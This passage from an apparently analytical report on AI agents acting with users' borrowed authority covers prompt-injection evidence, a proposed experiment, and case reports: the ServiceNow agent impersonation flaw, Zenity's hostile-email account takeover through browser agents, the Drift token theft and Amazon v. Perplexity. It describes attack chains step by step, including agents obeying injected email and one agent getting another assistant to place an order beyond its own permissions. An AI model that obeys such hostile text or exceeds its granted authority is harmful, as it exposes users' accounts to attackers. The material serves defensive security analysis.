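Wu and colleagues describe email accounts as the root of trust for a person's digital identity and mention that mailboxes hold authentication messages, but the private mail in their theft test was made-up billing information. Forwarding a reset link would require the same operations, searching and sending, so the 77% theft success rate in the controlled trials is the nearest available evidence. The rate for reset links could be lower, because a model may treat a login code as more sensitive than a bill, and the attacker has to use the code before it expires. It could also be higher, because a request to deal with a login problem is an ordinary part of managing mail.

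One of the tests by Shi and colleagues nearly had the parts needed to show whether a password or code taken from one place opened an account somewhere else. It used a group of agents, including one that managed the user's profile and passwords, one that handled email and one that browsed the web. But the result is a single attack rate for all the benchmark's tasks, which does not show whether this happened. Even a benchmark in which attackers steal login codes would not show it if the test ended as soon as the code reached them.

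Inherited sessions are missing from these experiments for a more technical reason. Zhu and colleagues tested agents that call named operations, but left those that operate a browser or computer for later work. Shi and colleagues also excluded agents that click on a screen. A rule can distinguish "send email to Alice" from "send email to Eve", but a click at a given position on a page could do either. An agent in the user's logged-in browser also has no scopes for MiniScope to reduce. Systems that intercept the browser's web requests, such as ceLLMate, described in Zhou and Zhang's survey, have more information to check, because a request contains an address and usually the details of the action. Researchers have reported an account takeover through a browser agent, but one case is not enough to estimate how often such attacks succeed.

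A direct experiment would test the same agent with each of three kinds of access: a logged-in browser, a token for reading all mail, and a separate mailbox that receives no recovery messages. Test services with different recovery rules would stand in for the user's other accounts. The researchers would count how many of these accounts an attacker entered, how many he could have entered, and how many of the user's tasks the agent completed. The access-graph model predicts that an attacker could not use the separate mailbox to enter any of the accounts by emailed link, however often the agent obeyed him. It cannot predict how often he would succeed with the browser or the token, or how much useful work the agent could still do from the separate mailbox.

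## Case reports: flaws, breaches and a court dispute

Without such an experiment, the evidence of how borrowed authority fails in practice comes from individual cases. In two, security researchers showed what an attacker could do. In a third, thieves copied data from hundreds of organizations. The fourth is a lawsuit about agents that did what their users wanted.

### How an outsider could act as any ServiceNow user

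ServiceNow sells software that large organizations use for internal requests, such as ordering a laptop or reporting a fault. Employees can send requests to its chatbot, Virtual Agent, from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. In 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that an outsider could use this kind of connection to act as any ServiceNow user and direct AI agents with that user's rights. Costello describes the flaw, CVE-2025-12420, in AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*.

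When a message arrives from Slack, ServiceNow must identify the program that sent it and the employee who wrote it. The program proves its identity with a fixed secret, which works like a password. ServiceNow can then automatically match the writer to an employee's account, which it calls auto-linking. When ServiceNow added connections for outside AI agents, it gave every customer the same secret, so anyone who learned it could use it at any organization where these connections were active. Auto-linking on these connections required only an email address.

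An email address identifies an account but doesn't verify who is typing it. In the access graph, ServiceNow had added a route whose only real authenticator was the shared secret. The normal route is graded high, since an administrator might log in with a security key. The added route is graded low at best, and none for anyone who already had the secret. It let the outsider bypass multi-factor login and single sign-on (one company login for many services), although both worked as intended.

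Costello considers the danger of the impersonation alone relatively small. The outsider could write to a company's support staff as the administrator, but their replies went to an address he did not control. The AI agents made the flaw critical, because they could carry out a request even if he never saw their answers. In Costello's demonstration, authority passed through these stages:

| What the outsider had | What it opened | The limit that failed |
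|---|---|---|
| The shared secret | The channel for outside programs | The secret was the same for every customer |
| An administrator's email address | A conversation in the administrator's name | Linking required no proof of identity |
| That conversation | AI agents with the administrator's rights | Agents could run without anyone having deployed them there |
| An agent that could create records | A new account with the administrator role | The agent had no ceiling on what it could create |
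| The new account | A normal login, after a password reset | None: the reset worked as designed |

Any active agent would run outside testing if the user in the conversation had the necessary permissions, even if nobody had deployed the agent to a channel. People who knew the software generally believed that deployment was required. ServiceNow supplied one such agent with the product as a sample. It could create records in any table, including the one that assigns roles to users, and companies had it whether or not they had ever used it.

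ServiceNow had also built a separate entrance for outside agents. It required a ServiceNow account, and Costello reports that nobody could bypass this requirement. But it sent requests to the same queue as the chatbot's entrance, which had a weaker check, so an outsider could reach the agents that way instead.

#### Why confirmation did not help

The sample agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it asked the user in the conversation. ServiceNow treated the outsider as that user, so he could approve his own requests. Many participants in Yan's study weakened this kind of protection by approving too much. In the ServiceNow case, the real administrator's care would not have helped, because she would not have received the prompts.

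The agent followed an instruction that appeared to come from an administrator, through the channel where it expected instructions, so this was not a prompt injection either. A model that perfectly ignored commands hidden in emails would have had no reason to refuse this one. A limit on the agent would have helped more. Under the intersection rule, an agent whose ceiling covers only support tickets cannot create an administrator, whoever asks. The official record classifies the weakness as execution with unnecessary privileges, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. Costello told the site that attackers can do more at companies that have built more agents for powerful or sensitive tasks.

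#### The repair, and whether anyone used the flaw

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow replaced the secret, removed the sample agent, and on 30 October updated most of the systems it runs for customers (The Hacker News, 2026). Customers who run the software themselves had to install the update. The flaw became public on 12 January 2026, according to *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

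ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop, and an assessment in the vulnerability database GCVE lists exploitation as "none". The case is therefore a demonstrated flaw, not a known breach. But Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs do not show whether an impostor began a conversation. That makes the lack of evidence less reassuring. An investigator would have to look for other signs, such as an unusual network address or a new account with an outside email address.

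AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability uncovered to date. The official description is limited to an outsider being able to impersonate a user and do what that user may do. But if that user is an administrator, this covers most of what Costello demonstrated. His statement to TechInformed that all customers were at risk is harder to support, because the flaw affected only certain versions of two applications.

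Replacing the secret made the route harder to enter, and removing the sample agent reduced what an intruder could do after entering. Costello points out that neither repair stops a company from building its own equally powerful agent and linking outside identities to accounts by email address alone.

He recommends requiring a second factor whenever ServiceNow links an outside identity to an account, which would have stopped the impersonation. He also wants companies to review agents before they are deployed and switch off any that nobody needs. Requiring single sign-on for every login would not have been enough, because an outsider directing the agent as an administrator could have used it to allow other kinds of login.

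### An open mail session as a way into other accounts

In August 2026 the security company Zenity reported that an attacker could use a hostile email to take over a user's accounts at other services through Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, while the extension was working in the user's open mail session. As described in SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, this is the closest published case to the reset example that introduced the access graphs.

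The first credential was a session that the user had opened properly. Access to the mailbox then provided the codes that other services send, and those services accepted them because they were genuine, which is an example of the transitive trust problem. The agent's resistance to prompt injection failed, so this case did depend on an agent's decisions, and a model that reliably ignored the email would have prevented it.

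Zenity reported its findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic classified them as "informative". Companies usually apply this label to vulnerability reports that they do not plan to treat as defects needing their own fix. SecurityWeek describes the issues as still unpatched.

Zenity also demonstrated attacks on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI acknowledged Zenity's report. According to SecurityWeek, no easy patch exists because the attacks rely on such a browser's intended function of reading web pages and acting on them at sites where the user is logged in.

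This is right about the general problem but too pessimistic about mail. A user could keep the agent out of the mailbox that receives her recovery messages and still let it read and act on other pages. The mail provider could also ask for further proof before showing those messages, as Li and colleagues proposed. Either measure would stop the agent from using the messages to get into her other accounts, even if it still obeyed hostile text.

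Browsers' same-origin policy stops a page on one site from reading pages on another. It does not restrict an agent that works across all of a user's tabs, because the agent acts in each tab as the user would. Zenity compares the result to cross-site request forgery, the attack in NIST's example of the malicious link and the bank. Many sites defend against that attack by putting in each form a secret value that a hostile page cannot read. This defense does not stop an agent that fills in the bank's genuine form, because the form already contains the value.

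One of the Atlas demonstrations also shows that an agent's effective authority can exceed its granted permissions. The browser's agent could not complete a purchase itself, but it got the shopping site's own AI assistant to place the order.

### Stolen tokens without an agent's decision

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat assistant that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies connected it to their customer records at Salesforce, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for these connections. In August 2025 intruders used stolen tokens to copy data out of Salesforce. Google's threat researchers said more than 700 organizations were potentially affected.

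Mandiant, which Salesloft hired to investigate, traced the theft to intruders who had access to Salesloft's account at the code-hosting service GitHub between March and June 2025. They later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens, which gave them access to customers' Salesforce records. According to Google, they then searched the copied records for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Any credentials they found could have given them access to further systems.

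No decision by a language model affected the outcome. The intruders would have gained the same access from any product that stored the same tokens, and a model that resisted every injected instruction would not have hindered them. Stronger customer logins would not have helped either, since the tokens worked without a login.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active access and refresh tokens. That ended the intruders' access, but they still had the data, and any credentials they had found in it, such as passwords, had to be replaced by each customer. If the tokens had been tied to a cryptographic key, a copied token would have been useless without the key, although intruders with enough control of Drift's systems might have been able to use the key as well. Narrower scopes would have limited the loss whether or not the intruders could use the key.

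The case matters for agents because their providers often hold tokens for many users at once. A user can check every permission she grants an agent and still not know how well its provider protects her tokens.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In each of the cases above, the account's owner would have objected if she had known about it. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, by contrast, is about agents that customers deliberately let into their accounts. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser whose AI assistant can shop for the user. Amazon sued in November 2025, arguing that the customer's permission was not enough.

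Comet runs on the user's own computer. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Comet's assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser carries out those instructions, so Amazon receives requests from its customer's browser, under the customer's session.

#### The first ruling

Amazon relied on a California law and on the similar Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 US anti-hacking law that prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. In March 2026 Judge Chesney, of the federal district court in Northern California, ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge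 Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*.

On this reasoning, a customer can't give an agent access if the shop objects. The reasoning follows an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company had its users' consent to enter their Facebook accounts but continued after Facebook told it to stop. The order against Perplexity never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had put the order on hold.

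#### What each side argued

Perplexity told the appeals court that "access" means gaining entry to a computer system and that its own computers had never entered Amazon's. Amazon sent its pages to the customer's browser, and the screenshots went to Perplexity separately. Perplexity compared the assistant to autofill, which also acts for the user when it enters a saved address or card number. The company has presented the case as a dispute about people's right to choose which AI they use.

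Amazon replied that filling in an address is not comparable to receiving instructions from a company's servers about where to go next. It argued that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed it. Amazon also accused Perplexity of concealing when Comet was shopping for someone, creating security risks, and ignoring repeated requests to stop.

Both sides also have commercial reasons for their positions. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity said Amazon wanted to keep out agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. A shop that earns money from advertising does have that interest, but this doesn't make its objections to undisclosed agents wrong. Perplexity needs access to large shops to make its assistant useful.

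#### The appeals court's answer

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. The court held that when a user gives Perplexity's agent a task on Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* gives the court's reasons. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and the act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the court took to mean a person, not an AI tool. The court also relied on the principle that judges should read unclear criminal laws narrowly. It reasoned that a broader reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

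The legal commentator Kieran McCarthy had sharply criticized the first ruling, and he thinks the appeals court agreed with him (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law.

The court held that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not need to decide whether a customer's permission outweighs a shop's refusal. It was ruling only on whether Amazon was likely to win, and it limited its holding to the evidence then before it.

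The result could depend on where the agent's browser runs. In ChatGPT's agent mode, as Michael and Roesner described it, the browser runs on a remote computer. If the provider's own machines contact the shop, the provider cannot argue that it never communicates with the shop directly. Two agents with the same customer's consent could then be treated differently under the anti-hacking law for making the same purchase.

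On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported the next day.

#### From hacking law to contract

Amazon then began relying on its agreement with its customers. On 20 September it started blocking Muse, an AI assistant that Meta had launched earlier that month. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorized AI agent violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day that also relied on contract law. Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

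A contract with the customer is an awkward way to control an agent's maker. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that Amazon's complaints were about Meta, while the Conditions of Use bind the customer. Amazon objected that Meta had not announced Muse's visits, that the agent did not identify itself, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. A customer who broke the conditions could do little about any of these things.

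Meta had already responded to the last point by saying that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Meta keeps them in secure storage, and the agent can use them without seeing them. Both companies may be right, since Meta can store a password that its language model never reads. This makes it harder to trick the agent into revealing the password, but the agent can still do whatever the logged-in account allows. The store itself also has to be secure, as with Drift.

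The dispute also shows why an agent's maker may prefer impersonation to delegation. Websites use a file named robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid, but the file cannot enforce those instructions. Search Engine Journal found that Amazon's file listed 99 programs, including Perplexity's crawler, that should stay off the entire site. Muse had no name that Amazon could list, and Meta had written that the agent's browsing would appear as the user's own activity. Amazon could more easily have turned away an agent that identified itself.

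Amazon nevertheless recognized at least some of Muse's visits. South observes that a browser agent's actions are nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's, but that difficulty does not guarantee that an agent can stay hidden. Amazon has not shown how many of Muse's visits it missed or how many human shoppers it blocked by mistake.

#### Where the case stands

Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss Amazon's amended lawsuit. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November 2026, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had removed part of the lawsuit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.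 That ruling does not mean Amazon has proved those claims.

Under the appeals court's August decision, the provider of an agent designed like the Comet assistant is unlikely to break the federal anti-hacking law by helping a customer use her own account with her consent. The decision does not require Amazon to give the agent access, and it does not protect the customer if she has agreed not to use one.

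### Why a case is not a rate

One working demonstration shows that a failure is possible. Estimating how often such failures happen would require data such as how many products researchers examined without finding a flaw and how many attackers tried to exploit one. Security companies choose targets where they expect a weakness and have little reason to publish failed attacks.

Published cases can also leave out successful attacks. When an intruder acts under a user's name, the logs may look normal, and a victim who never notices the attack will not report it. This undetected misuse makes failures seem rarer than they are. Selective publication can have the opposite effect, and the cases do not show which error is larger.

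The Drift case affected more than 700 organizations, but the intruders got their tokens from one provider. The number of victims therefore shows how far a single theft can spread, but it is no basis for estimating how likely another provider is to lose its customers' tokens next year.
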